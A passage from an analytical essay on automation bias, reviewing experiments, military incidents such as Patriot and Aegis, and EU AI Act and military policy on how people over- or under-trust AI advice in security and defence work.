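Seeing one earlier false alarm seems to have removed the AI's influence on the decision to launch. The percentages correspond to about 11 of 35 people, 4 of 44 and 3 of 34, so the benefit could be anywhere from 5 to 40 percentage points. The participants were also answering a survey, with no career or country at stake and no chain of command.

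The AI greatly overstated the danger in both the earlier failure and the test. Judging by the Berlin results, failure exposure should work best when the two failures are of the same kind, as they were here. The experiment doesn't show whether people who have seen a false alarm would also notice an attack that the AI missed.

The experiment also doesn't show that participants became better at telling good advice from bad. An AI that has been badly wrong once in four crises deserves less trust, and participants may have stopped listening to it altogether. Testing this would have required one more crisis at the end, in which the indicators were hard to read and the AI was right to raise the alarm, to see whether participants would dismiss a correct alarm too.

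### Looking at the evidence and still missing it

The Berlin experiments suggest that replacing exposure to failures with compulsory checks would prevent only some of the errors, even if exposure works by making people check. Of the 11 students in the 2010 experiment who accepted the final false diagnosis, six had not looked at everything they needed, but five had. When the experimenters stopped the simulation and asked these five what they had seen, only one could describe the contradiction. Three of the others remembered a normal nitrogen flow when the reading had been far below normal.

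In a related experiment from the same laboratory, 18 of 42 students accepted the aid's first false diagnosis, while only one of 14 students working without an aid got that fault wrong. Eleven of the 18 had opened every reading they needed. The students who caught the error slowed down when a reading didn't fit the diagnosis. Those who missed it carried out the check without thinking about the result, spending no longer on each reading than they had when the aid was right.

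A rule might require analysts to enter a detail they could get only by reading the log carefully, such as the country of the login or the size of the upload, rather than just to open the log. The Berlin experiments did not test this. One obvious weakness is that an analyst can copy "Romania" into a box without asking why a colleague in Leeds is logging in from there.

Experience with drivers gives reason for caution about forcing people to pay attention. Tesla's Autopilot system requires drivers to hold the steering wheel and alerts them if they let go. According to Kahn and colleagues, investigators of Autopilot's first fatal crash in the United States, in 2016, found that the driver had been watching a film and had ignored several alerts. In December 2023, after regulators had examined nearly a thousand crashes, Tesla recalled two million cars for a software update that made the alerts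 more prominent and suspended automatic steering for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention. The regulators opened a new investigation four months later, and it isn't clear how well the changes worked.

### Judging before seeing the verdict

Another approach is a judge-first procedure, in which the analyst records her judgment before the AI's verdict appears. She then can't use the verdict as a reason not to look at the evidence. Because her judgment is on record, both she and the system can detect when it differs from the AI's.

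Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this and similar methods in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). Some participants had to decide before they saw an AI's suggestion, some saw it only if they asked, and some had to wait for it. These designs reduced over-reliance on the AI more than simply explaining its suggestions did. But participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most, and the designs helped people who enjoy hard thinking more than they helped others. An employer can insist on an unpopular procedure, but analysts who dislike it will find ways round it, most easily by clicking "harmless" every time and waiting for the tool's answer.

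In the more recent West Point experiment, all participants answered before seeing the advice, and wrong advice still led some cadets and members of the public to abandon correct first answers. No group saw the advice first for comparison, so answering first may have prevented many other errors.

The procedure also gives up much of the time the tool was meant to save. In Bono's phishing trial, analysts with AI verdicts were only about a tenth faster than those without, so a full unaided reading first would have eliminated the gain. The loss would be larger with a tool that searches several databases before the analyst has opened the ticket. Judge-first procedures are most practical where a first look is quick, or where a mistake would do so much harm that speed hardly matters. They are least suited to missile defence, where a crew may have only seconds to decide.

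These changes to the task don't help with attacks that never produce an alert, because there is no ticket on which to record a judgment. To catch those, an operations centre would have to give analysts time to search for attacks without a prompt from the tool.

### Explanations and confidence displays

Whether a tool's explanations make it easier to check, as designers often hope, depends on what they contain. "Routine software update" contains nothing specific for an analyst to test. If the explanation is "Upload to the vendor's update server at 02:14", with a link to the log entry, she can check in a few seconds whether the server belongs to the vendor. The false reasons in the phishing trial were like "Routine software update".

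In Hood's experiments with intelligence professionals, the fuller explanations improved accuracy without moving people closer to the agent's suggestions. But people who considered themselves experts engaged only reluctantly with the more sophisticated output. Hood suggests that letting people choose the format may matter more than the amount of explanation.

Hood also recommends that agencies standardise how AI tools present their advice, which is hard to reconcile with letting each analyst choose a format. A sensible compromise would be for each analyst to choose once and keep that format, but Hood did not test this.

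Confidence scores can save an analyst time and make her more accurate by showing her which alerts to check, which a general warning can't do. Suppose a tool labels 100 alerts harmless, but five are actually attacks. If it marks ten of the 100 as uncertain, and four of the attacks are among them, she will find those four by checking just ten alerts. If she checked ten of the 100 at random, she would find an average of 0.5 attacks.

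The same display does harm when the errors carry high confidence. If all five errors are among the 90 confident labels, the analyst spends her effort on the other ten alerts and finds none of them. Attackers have an incentive to cause this, since an attack that resembles normal activity closely enough to be labelled "harmless" may well be labelled so with high confidence. The preference for confident wording that Malamas and Koutras observed helps only to the extent that the confidence is justified. An operations centre should check this by comparing past scores with the outcomes of its investigations before it shows the scores to analysts.

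Giving people more information can also overwhelm them. Kahn and colleagues discuss Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after ice led to inconsistent speed readings and the autopilot shut off. The crew put the aircraft into a stall, and the system presented so many warnings that they struggled to recognise what was happening. The "explanation load" in Singh's interviews is a milder version of the same problem.

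### Being accountable for the right thing

A manager might instead leave the screen unchanged and hold analysts responsible for their verdicts. Experiments give mixed results on whether this reduces automation bias, and the effect seems to depend on the details.

In *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick varied what people in a simulated flight task were accountable for. Those accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors of omission and commission. Accountability for other parts of the job, such as responding quickly, did not reduce these errors. Many security teams track closed tickets and average response times because they are easy to measure. The study suggests that holding analysts accountable for the accuracy of their decisions would do more to reduce automation bias.

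Professional pilots did not respond in the same way. In *Automation bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues made some pilots accountable in a simulated modern cockpit and found no significant effect on their performance, perhaps because professionals already expect to answer for their mistakes. Pilots who said they felt accountable for how they used the automation checked it more and made fewer errors. But this was an after-the-fact analysis, and conscientious pilots may be more likely both to feel accountable and to check. In *Check the box!*, telling people that they were responsible for choosing job applicants also had no effect on checking.

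Security analysts probably fall between the students and the pilots. They know they could lose their job over a missed attack, but they also know that few closed tickets are checked again. Regularly reviewing a random sample of closed tickets would hold analysts accountable for accuracy in practice. This takes a reviewer's time, and the review will suffer from the same bias if the reviewer sees the AI's verdict first.

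Accountability can increase automation bias if analysts have to justify their verdicts only when they override the tool, because agreeing is then less work. Asking for one line of evidence for every verdict removes that incentive, but it adds perhaps half a minute to each ticket, or an hour and 40 minutes on a day with 200 alerts.

### Patriot and Aegis

An organisation can encourage or discourage reliance on a machine through its rules, staffing and drills, even when the machine stays much the same. Kahn and colleagues illustrate this with two American air-defence systems, the Army's Patriot and the Navy's Aegis. Both track aircraft and missiles by radar and can guide a missile to intercept them. With either system, crews can identify each track by hand, let the system do it, or let the system fire on its own unless somebody stops it.

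The Army's 2002 guidance made automatic engagement the default for Patriot, partly because a crew has very little time to react to a ballistic missile. Critics said the training consisted of rote drills and gave little practice in judgment. The Army also regarded Patriot's performance in the 1991 Gulf War as a success, which gave crews another reason to trust it.

In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units twice misidentified allied aircraft, and three people died. A review by the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, blamed a series of human and technical failures, including operating rules and displays that did not suit the mission. In some of that year's friendly-fire incidents, a person had to confirm the engagement because the system was not in its fully automatic mode. The operator approved it even though the system had misidentified the aircraft. Requiring human approval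 did little to prevent these errors because the rest of the job had taught crews to approve.

The Navy tended to rely on the crew. On an Aegis ship, several qualified sailors take part in identifying a track, and they can do so by hand even when the system is running automatically. A 1991 Navy training manual says that the equipment that recognises friendly aircraft may be malfunctioning and tells crews to get other units to look at the contact if time allows.

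Yet in 1988 the USS *Vincennes*, one of the first ships with Aegis, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed nearly 300 people. The system had correctly shown a climbing civilian aircraft, but the crew, who were fighting Iranian boats and had intelligence of a possible attack, reported a descending military one. This was the opposite of the Patriot failure, because better use of the system's output would have saved the airliner. The incident also shows that people looking at the same display can make the same mistake, as did the pilots who remembered signs of a fire that weren't there.

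The comparison helps show how rules and habits affect reliance, but not which policy is safer. It covers a handful of accidents over 15 years and doesn't count the times either crew was right. Patriot crews also faced ballistic missiles, for which slow identification can be fatal. The Navy manual appeared three years after the *Vincennes* shootdown and may reflect lessons from it, so it is weak evidence of how that crew had learned to treat the system.

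Security teams make the same choice when they set a default. A triage tool can close a "harmless" alert after ten minutes unless an analyst objects, or leave it open until an analyst agrees. The experience of the Patriot crews suggests that the second setting may not be much safer if analysts have a long queue, a target for clearing it and no practice in disagreeing.

### One alert in a redesigned process

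Several of these remedies can be combined in one procedure. It could be applied to the laptop alert from the start, in which a login from an unfamiliar country came before a large upload. The analyst currently reads the tool's "harmless" label and summary, then closes the ticket in about a minute.

In the redesigned process, she first sees the alert and the log without the tool's label. She has two minutes to record "malicious", "harmless" or "unsure", along with the log entry that most influenced her. She notes the foreign login and chooses "malicious". The tool's verdict then appears, and she spends a minute reading it. Because it differs from hers, the system won't let her close the ticket until she answers a question that distinguishes between the two explanations, in this case who owns the server that received the files. She spends another three minutes finding out that the server has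 nothing to do with software updates, which brings the total time for the alert to six minutes instead of one.

Had she agreed with the tool, she would have closed the ticket after three minutes. If both were wrong, nothing in the procedure would have caught the error. Its protection therefore depends on how often analysts miss attacks by themselves (*u*) and how often those who were right at first give in to the tool (*s*):

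share of mislabelled attacks missed = 1 − (1 − *u*) × (1 − *s*)

Analysts without AI missed 17 per cent of the attacks that the phishing tool had wrongly cleared. If one in ten of those who were right then switched to the tool's verdict, which is roughly the illustrative rate for the West Point cadets, the team would miss 25 per cent. That is well below the 46 per cent missed by analysts who saw the verdict from the start. But if 35 per cent switched, as the young members of the public may have done, the team would miss 46 per cent and the extra work would achieve nothing. These figures come from different people doing different tasks, so they can't predict the result in a real operations centre, but they show that most of the benefit depends on the check after a disagreement, not on the first judgment alone.

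For 100 alerts, the first judgments take 200 minutes. Disagreements would be common, since analysts without AI in the phishing trial called about a third of the harmless emails malicious. If 30 alerts need the extra check, that adds 90 minutes. Together, these steps would raise the total from an hour and 40 minutes to about six and a half hours, and few teams could spare the time.

Applying the procedure to 20 of the 100 alerts would add about an hour. The team could choose those 20 at random or pick alerts about the machines that matter most. It should not choose them by the tool's verdict or confidence, because analysts would soon learn to infer the tool's output from seeing the long form.

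The last part of the design is to plant errors. Each day, the system adds two old attacks, falsely labeled "harmless," to the analyst's alerts and tells her the truth after she closes each ticket. These take six minutes each, so they add at most 12 minutes to her day. They let her regularly see the tool fail and show her manager how often she accepts a wrong verdict. Some should appear among the alerts she handles the quick way, since she is most likely to rely on the tool there. With two a day, it would take about a month to estimate one analyst's rate of accepting wrong verdicts to within 15 percentage points.

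Planted errors also make the tool appear less accurate. If it mislabels one alert in 100, two planted errors a day triple the number of mistakes the analyst encounters. She will probably check more, as the students in Berlin did. She may also start rejecting correct verdicts, so the manager needs to count those rejections too.

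## The case that distrust of correct advice costs more

An analyst who checks more may also reject more correct advice. In Bono's phishing trial, each analyst who was shown the agent's verdicts saw 23 correct ones and two that Bono had falsified. On average, they followed one false verdict and overruled about three correct ones. They missed about as many attacks by overruling correct "malicious" verdicts as by trusting the false verdict that an attack was safe. An analyst who accepted every verdict without reading the emails would have made about half as many errors and missed about the same number of attacks.

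These analysts may have trusted their own reading rather than distrusted AI, and Bono's payments favoured calling a doubtful email malicious. But his figures illustrate the main argument for worrying more about distrust. A reliable aid gives far more correct advice than wrong advice, so the harm from rejecting a slightly larger share of the correct advice can outweigh the benefit of following a much smaller share of the wrong advice. If so, accepting a good tool's output unchecked is often the right policy, and a campaign against over-trust may cause more errors than it prevents.

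### When a check is worth making

An analyst has reason to check a verdict when the expected benefit exceeds the cost:

*p* × *c* × *L* > *k*

Here *p* is the chance that the verdict is wrong, *c* is the chance that a check would catch the error, *L* is the loss that catching it would avoid, and *k* is the cost of the check. The figures below are invented.

Suppose a tool labels an alert about advertising software on one laptop "harmless". The tool is wrong about such alerts one time in 500, a check catches four in five of its errors, and a missed infection costs £500 to clean up later. A check therefore saves 0.002 × 0.8 × £500, or 80p, on average. If it takes two minutes of an analyst's time, which costs £1.50, she should accept the label.

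Now suppose the tool gives the same label to an unusual login on the server that controls a city's water pumps. The error rate and the chance of catching an error are the same, but a missed intrusion would cost £1 million. The expected benefit of investigating is now £1,600, so an hour's investigation at £45 is worth it. The analyst could reasonably skip it only if the tool were wrong less than about once in 18,000 times.

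In a busy team, *k* also includes the value of whatever the analyst would otherwise have done. Two minutes spent confirming a correct label could have gone to investigating an attack further down the queue.

Checks can also introduce errors. Analysts without AI in the phishing trial called about a third of the harmless emails malicious, so a second look by a person doesn't always improve on the tool's answer. If a check overturns a correct verdict with probability *f*, at a cost of *M*, the condition becomes:

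*p* × *c* × *L* > *k* + (1 − *p*) × *f* × *M*

For the laptop, a 5 per cent chance of starting a needless £20 investigation would add about £1 to the cost of each check.

An analyst who follows this rule will occasionally close a ticket on a real attack. In hindsight, her decision will look like automation bias even if her policy was sound. Her manager may never notice the opposite mistake, because an hour wasted on a harmless alert rarely leads to an inquiry. Kahn and colleagues cite research showing that people blame harmful actions more than equally harmful inaction, which may be one reason automation bias gets more attention than algorithm aversion.

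### How a warning can trade one error for another

After a general warning, an analyst has reason to doubt the tool but doesn't know which verdicts to doubt. For example, a tool might label 100 alerts, 90 of them correctly.

| | Before the warning | After the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels that the analyst follows (out of 10) | 6 | 4 |
| Correct labels that the analyst rejects (out of 90) | 4 | 9 |
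| Total errors | 10 | 13 |

The warning stops analysts from following two wrong labels but leads them to reject five more correct ones. It is worthwhile only if following a wrong label does more than 2.5 times as much harm as rejecting a correct one. A study that counted only the wrong labels analysts followed would report that the warning had cut automation bias by a third.

The break-even point rises as the aid improves. If the aid were right about 99 of 100 alerts and the warning changed the analyst's behaviour in the same proportions, the warning would prevent 0.2 errors and add 5.5. To break even, following a wrong label would have to do 27.5 times as much harm as rejecting a correct one. A warning that suits an unreliable tool can therefore become harmful after the tool is upgraded, unless someone rewrites the warning.

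In security work, whether it is worse to follow a wrong label or reject a correct one depends on the label. An analyst who rejects a correct "harmless" label wastes some time, while one who follows a wrong "harmless" label may let an intruder in. The second mistake could be thousands of times worse, so a warning about AI error would easily be worthwhile for these labels. With "malicious" labels, rejecting a correct one is worse because it leaves the attacker inside, while following a wrong one may mean disconnecting a colleague's laptop for an afternoon. A notice that "AI verdicts may be wrong" encourages analysts to doubt both kinds of label. Telling them to check "harmless" labels on important systems, and to act on "malicious" labels unless there is clear evidence against them, would keep most of the benefit and do much less harm.

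### Discrimination and caution

The warning in the example makes the analyst more cautious but hardly improves her ability to tell good advice from bad. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance, treats this ability as essential to appropriate reliance.

Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out faint signals, separates the two. Imagine that each label causes the analyst some amount of doubt, and that she rejects it when her doubt passes a threshold. A more cautious analyst has a lower threshold, so she rejects more labels of both kinds. An analyst who discriminates better feels more doubt about wrong labels than about correct ones. The usual measure of discrimination is:

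*d′* = *z*(share of wrong advice rejected) − *z*(share of correct advice rejected)

The function *z* converts a share into a position on the bell curve: 50 per cent becomes 0 and 84 per cent becomes about 1. Before the warning, the analyst rejected 40 per cent of wrong labels and 4.4 per cent of correct ones, which gives a *d′* of 1.45. After it, she rejected 60 per cent and 10 per cent, which gives a *d′* of 1.53. Nearly all of the change came from greater caution. If she had rejected 60 per cent of the wrong labels and still only 4.4 per cent of the correct ones, *d′* would have risen to 1.95.

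### Experiments that count rejected advice

Researchers have paid less attention to people rejecting correct advice than to people accepting wrong advice, although *The Decision to Verify* (2026) argues that the first error can be just as harmful. Bono's trial measured both errors in security analysts, but every analyst who saw the agent's verdicts received the same warning. The few recent experiments that measured both errors and varied what people learn about AI error have mostly used students and members of the public.

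The clearest example of a warning doing more harm than good comes from Estonia. *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* (Puppart and Aru, 2025) describes an experiment in which 36 pupils in their last year of school were given eight maths puzzles with answers from ChatGPT, half of them wrong. All the pupils read a short introduction to ChatGPT and its strengths. A randomly chosen 19 spent about three and a half minutes longer reading about how it works, where it fails and how to use it wisely, with screenshots of real mistakes.

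| | Introduction only | Introduction and lesson |
|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong recommendations | 56% | 49% |
| Rejected correct recommendations | 19% | 37% |

The rise in rejected correct advice is unlikely to be due to chance, but it could be anywhere from about 2 to 33 percentage points. The lesson's effect on how often pupils followed wrong advice could be anywhere from a 27-point decrease to a 13-point increase. If the averages are accurate, *d′*, which measures how well the pupils told good recommendations from bad, fell from about 0.7 to 0.4.

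The break-even ratio is again about 2.5, by coincidence. But Puppart and Aru chose these puzzles so that ChatGPT was right on only half of them. If it had been right on 90% and the pupils had responded the same way, the lesson would have added about 22 rejections of correct answers for each wrong answer it prevented.

The lesson may have caused a general aversion to ChatGPT. Puppart and Aru doubt this, because aversion should also have made pupils follow less wrong advice. But pupils who read the lesson did follow somewhat less wrong advice, and the study was too small to show whether the true fall was as large as the rise in rejections of correct advice. Pupils who spent longer deciding also tended to reject more of both correct and wrong advice, which looks more like caution than an ability to tell them apart.

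The experiment probably overstates the lasting harm of doubt. Pupils had to accept or decline ChatGPT's recommendation before choosing an answer of their own, and declining it removed that answer from the options. A pupil who declined a correct recommendation could therefore no longer get the puzzle right. A security analyst who doubts a correct label can check the log, find no reason to reject the label and then accept it, so her doubt may delay her without causing an error.

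In *Interacting with fallible AI*, Peters and Scharlau (2025) tested an instruction to stay sceptical and review every piece of AI advice, which resembles what many employers tell their staff. They randomly assigned 131 German-speaking university students and online volunteers to read either this instruction or neutral information. Some participants sorted abstract shapes into two types, and others judged whether pictures were real or AI-generated. Everyone did the task alone and then again with advice that supposedly came from an AI. The advice became much less accurate partway through.

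The sceptical instruction made performance worse, even though the advice included a run of errors that should have made scepticism useful. The instruction did not change how much trust or distrust people reported. Performance may have suffered because many participants had no good way to review the advice. In a pilot test of the shapes task, a few people never worked out the sorting rules and did little better than guessing. Telling such people to review the AI's answer may lead them to replace it with a guess.

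Other experiments have found no such drawback. Puppart and Aru cite *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) as evidence that reminders to verify a language model's advice can reduce both kinds of error, and they say a five-minute lesson by Morrill and Noetel did the same. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) also reports that an AI-literacy lesson improved how students managed their use of a language model in a science task.

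The tissue-sorting experiments by Vicente and Matute provide more detailed evidence against an automatic trade-off. Participants saw some samples that the AI always mislabelled and others, with an equally close mix of cells, that it labelled correctly. The table shows how often participants misclassified the correctly labelled samples.

| Experiment | Warned of AI error | No warning | Without AI labels |
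|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7% | 5% | – |
| 2 | 6% | 6% | – |
| 3 | 5% | 3% | 13% |

The small differences between warned and unwarned participants could easily be due to chance. Warned participants in the third experiment also made fewer errors on these samples than people without the AI's labels, so they seem to have gone on using its correct advice. (For the first experiment, the table gives the group that read "20% wrong".)

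However, this is a weak test of whether warnings lead people to reject good advice. The cells were in plain view, and people could usually see that a correct label was correct, so a warning could do little harm. An analyst looking at an ambiguous login has much more reason to doubt a correct label, and nobody has measured how a warning affects her.

A warning could also neither prevent errors nor cause them, if people stop noticing it. *The Transparency Trap* (2026) suggests that this may happen when people see the same disclaimer repeatedly, or that they may instead take it as a sign of honesty and trust the system more.

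### What the West Point figures count

The aircraft experiment by Kahn and colleagues seems to show that distrust is the more common fault. They report that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4 per cent of the easier rounds with AI advice, and the young members of the public did so in 45.1 per cent. Both groups followed wrong advice far less often, and Kahn and colleagues conclude that people are more likely to discount correct advice than to accept incorrect advice.

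The figures can't support that conclusion, because they appear to count it as a rejection whenever someone received correct advice and kept her first answer. A cadet who had already identified the aircraft correctly had nothing to change when the AI gave the same answer. The AI was right in about half of the cadets' 516 rounds, or roughly 258. The reported 229 rejections would be nearly nine in ten of these, which is implausible for people who said they were open to using AI. If the cadets' first answers were right as often as they were during practice, then in about 200 of the 229 "rejections" the cadet's first answer already matched the AI's.

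Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that people may keep an answer because they are confident in it, not because they distrust the AI. So the near-equal rates don't show whether cadets were better than the public at telling good advice from bad or just less willing to change their minds. To find out, the researchers would need to look only at rounds in which the advice contradicted the first answer, and compare how often each group switched when the advice was right and when it was wrong.

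### What happens after someone rejects the advice

The harm from distrusting correct advice depends on what a person does instead of following it. *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025), a study of community health workers in India, argues that over-reliance is the more serious problem. A worker who rejects a chatbot's correct answer falls back on her training, supervisors and peers, so the chatbot has at worst failed to help. If she follows a wrong answer, she may give a patient the wrong dose.

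That argument holds only where the fallback is safe. An analyst who rejects a correct "harmless" label carries out an ordinary investigation, but a warship's crew who believe that an attack is coming may fire if they reject such a label.

The standard example is the USS *Vincennes*, whose crew shot down an airliner in 1988 even though the Aegis system had correctly identified it as civilian. An Iraqi jet had struck another American ship, the USS *Stark*, a year earlier, which gave the crew one more reason to expect an attack.

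It is less clear whether the crew distrusted the system. In their West Point paper, Kahn and colleagues write that the crew rejected its output and substituted their own judgment. In their earlier comparison of Aegis with Patriot, they write only that the crew "did not seem to recognize the information". More trust in the system might have helped if the crew saw the correct identification and disbelieved it, but not if they misread the display under stress. In that case, they needed a clearer display or a second reader. The disaster shows how much harm can follow when people fail to use a correct output, but it is weak evidence that scepticism was the cause.

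### Attackers, rare errors and unknown error rates

The strongest reply to the case for unchecked acceptance is that some attackers try to defeat the tool. Advertising software isn't tailored to a company's triage tool, but a skilled intruder's attack may be. If he can buy the same product, he can adjust his attack until the product labels it harmless. The label on his alert is then almost certain to be wrong, however accurate the tool is on average. If he learns that analysts never check a certain kind of alert, he can also try to make his attack look like that kind.

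An experiment reported in The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* gives some idea of how much trust can reduce accuracy in such cases. The researchers deliberately used an AI model that was usually wrong on the questions they asked. People answered 27 per cent of them correctly by themselves but only 9 per cent with the AI. Paying them for correct answers raised this to 16 per cent. An attacker who finds a tool's weak spots puts its users in much the same position.

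Random checks offer some protection without requiring analysts to check everything. Suppose a team checks 5 per cent of its "harmless" labels at random and a check catches four attacks in five. An attacker has a 96 per cent chance of getting any one alert past the team. If he needs ten steps and each triggers an alert, his chance of getting through all ten falls to 66 per cent.

Average accuracy can also hide a concentration of errors in the alerts that matter most. A tool that is right about 990 of 1,000 alerts is 99 per cent accurate. But if ten of the alerts concern a new kind of attack and the tool gets five of those wrong, it does no better on them than a coin toss. An analyst who uses the overall error rate of 1 per cent in the checking rule will check far too few of those ten alerts.

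She would do better with a separate error rate for each kind of alert, but she rarely has one, because a team must check many verdicts to show that errors are rare. If it checks *n* randomly chosen verdicts of one kind and finds no errors, it can be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below about 3/*n*, assuming that its checks catch every error. The agent in the phishing trial made no mistakes on 93 real emails. Even if those emails were a fair sample, its true error rate could still be as high as about 3 per cent.

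In the laptop example, accepting the tool's verdict makes sense if the tool is wrong less than about once in 270 times. To show this, the team would need about 800 checked verdicts without an error, which a large operations centre might collect in a few weeks. For the water-pump server, it would need more than 50,000, which it will probably never have. Once it has enough error-free verdicts, the team can stop checking routine alerts, but it should keep investigating alerts on the water-pump server.

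## What laws and military policies assume about awareness

Several laws and military policies now mention automation bias by name, and they mostly treat it as something that people should know about. Under the European Union's AI Act, people who oversee certain AI systems must be able to stay aware of the bias. Nearly 60 states have endorsed a declaration that they should train military personnel to reduce it. None of these texts clearly requires anyone to measure how often people accept wrong advice.

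### Human oversight in the EU AI Act

The main duties in the EU's AI Act concern "high-risk" systems, which include many that police forces, border agencies and essential services use. Some duties fall on the provider, which develops the system and puts it on the market, and others on the deployer, which uses it. Article 14, on human oversight, requires the provider to supply a high-risk system in a way that enables the people overseeing it to "remain aware" of the tendency to over-rely on its output.

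Awareness is one of five abilities on the list. Overseers must also be able to understand the system's limits and spot malfunctions, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The provider must build oversight measures into the system where feasible, identify measures for the deployer to take, or do both.

Some of these abilities would do little for an analyst reading a "harmless" label. She can override the tool, but she needs a reason to, and a stop button doesn't help with an alert she has already closed. The general duty to design the system and its interface so that people can oversee it effectively is more promising. A provider might meet it by showing the foreign login next to the label. But Article 14 doesn't specify such measures or expressly require anyone to test whether overseers catch errors.

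The strictest rule applies to remote biometric identification, such as comparing faces in a crowd with a watch list. The deployer can't act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. How much this helps depends on how independent their judgments are. Suppose each person would accept 40 per cent of false matches. Both would accept only 16 per cent (0.4 × 0.4) if their errors were unrelated, but 40 per cent if the same resemblances fooled them both. Seeing the system's match first could make their errors overlap more, and Article 14 does not require them to judge before seeing it. The two-person rule doesn't apply to police, migration, border and asylum work if EU or national law considers it disproportionate.

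Providers and deployers don't have to follow any of this yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI took effect on 27 July 2026. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) describes it as the first formal set of amendments to the Act. The Omnibus left Article 14 unchanged but postponed the high-risk duties. According to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*, the duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses the Act itself lists, such as policing and border control, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU laws regulate.

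### Which security analysts it covers

The AI Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whatever kind of organisation uses them. This exclusion covers air-defence crews, intelligence agencies and the contractors who do such work for them. Its full text appears in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the law.

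The Act covers police work, and its definition of law enforcement includes preventing threats to public security. A police unit and a domestic intelligence service might therefore use the same software to look for the same terrorist network, but only the police would have to follow the Act. An article on Verfassungsblog, a blog about constitutional law, warns that national and public security are hard to separate in practice.

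For police and border agencies, coverage depends largely on whether the system assesses a particular person or piece of evidence. The examples below come from the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, *Law Enforcement* and *Migration, asylum and border control management* pages.

| Area | High-risk | Not high-risk |
|---|---|---|
| Police | Assessing whether an informant is credible; flagging people as possible extremists from their online posts | Linking crimes that the same offender may have committed; predicting where burglaries will happen |
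| Borders | Scoring the risk that a traveller poses; alerting patrols to people in satellite images | Forecasting migration from aggregate data |
| Essential services | Cameras and radar that protect a site's perimeter; pressure sensors in a water supply | Monitoring an electricity grid's networks for cyberattacks |

The last example suggests that Article 14 will not apply to most security operations centres. The law firm Mishcon de Reya quotes the relevant explanatory recital, under which components intended solely for cybersecurity don't count as safety components. An AI tool that labels suspicious logins to the server controlling a city's water pumps is therefore probably not high-risk, while an AI pressure sensor in the same water supply is. Yet an intruder on that server could do as much damage as a faulty sensor. The strongest evidence of automation bias in working security analysts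 comes from phishing triage, which would normally fall outside Article 14 too.

The Commission also excludes a system that warns a grid's control room about likely outages. One of its reasons is that the system only gives the operator more options, and a false alarm would not cause an outage. This overlooks errors of omission. Operators who rely on the warnings may stop looking for trouble themselves, so a missing warning could do harm. The Commission's better reason is that the system is one of several precautions and the grid can run safely without it, which holds as long as operators keep up the others. The examples accompany draft guidelines, so the Commission may still change them.

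In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier (2025) find a similar gap in the Act's exemptions. A provider can exempt a system in one of the listed areas by judging for itself that the system poses no significant risk, and it does not need a regulator's approval before putting the system on the market. One ground for exemption is that the system isn't meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review, but people can over-rely on a system that is only meant to support them.

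### AI literacy after the 2026 amendments

The Act's AI literacy duty covers many of the analysts whom Article 14 does not cover, because it isn't limited to high-risk systems. Providers and deployers previously had to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) changed Article 4 so that they must only take measures to help staff develop that knowledge. They don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

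The legislators explain that a strict duty did not suit every organisation and particularly burdened smaller firms. The change may reduce protection less than it seems to. Guaranteeing a level of knowledge would not have ensured that analysts checked the log, since an analyst could pass a test on how AI works and still accept a wrong label.

A more serious weakness is that an employer can comply without finding out how the teaching affects people's decisions. If a course led analysts to reject more correct advice, as the ChatGPT lesson did with the Estonian pupils, the employer could still claim to have supported their AI literacy.

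The Commission must publish practical examples of how to comply with Article 4, and a European board on AI must recommend common objectives. They could suggest that employers train analysts on a tool's past errors and then count how many new errors the analysts accept, though Article 4 requires neither.

### Military texts

The best-known international text on the subject is the 2023 Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. Under Provision G, quoted by Kahn and colleagues, states should train personnel to understand the capabilities and limits of military AI well enough to make sound judgments about its use and "to mitigate the risk of automation bias". The provision covers people who approve the use of AI as well as those who operate it, so a commander would need the training too.

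Provision G assumes that training improves people's understanding, and that better understanding reduces the bias. The West Point experiment offers little support for the second assumption, because the cadets' greater knowledge of AI did not explain their advantage over the public. A state could comply with Provision G by running courses, without checking whether its personnel had become better at rejecting wrong advice.

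A UN expert group on lethal autonomous weapons has gone further. Its provisional text of May 2025, as quoted by Kahn and colleagues, calls for measures to "detect, correct or mitigate, as much as possible, automation bias". To detect the bias, an armed force would have to test for it, perhaps by planting errors in an exercise. But the word "or" means a state could offer training as mitigation without ever measuring the bias. The text was still under negotiation, and it concerns weapons, not intelligence reports.

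American policy on military AI calls for appropriate levels of human judgment. Kahn supports this flexible wording because direct human control isn't always safer. For example, when a catapult launches an F/A-18 fighter from an aircraft carrier, the pilot keeps both hands off the control stick because the flight computer sets the angle more reliably. Under the Navy's manual, pilots stay "out of the loop" while closely monitoring the launch. That rule makes sense for a well-tested system doing one narrow job, but it would be a poor one for an analyst reading an AI-drafted assessment of a foreign government's intentions, because nobody can test the draft's reliability in the same way. "Appropriate" could cover both cases, but the word alone doesn't specify how much checking an agency should require or how to find out whether it happens. These international texts also don't settle what American,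 British or NATO intelligence bodies require of their analysts internally.

Kahn argues that armed forces are well placed to manage reliance on AI because they have unusual control over their users, through testing, doctrine and rigorous training. This is a good reason to expect more of them than of a private company. But training can also teach crews to approve whatever the system recommends, as critics said the Patriot training did.

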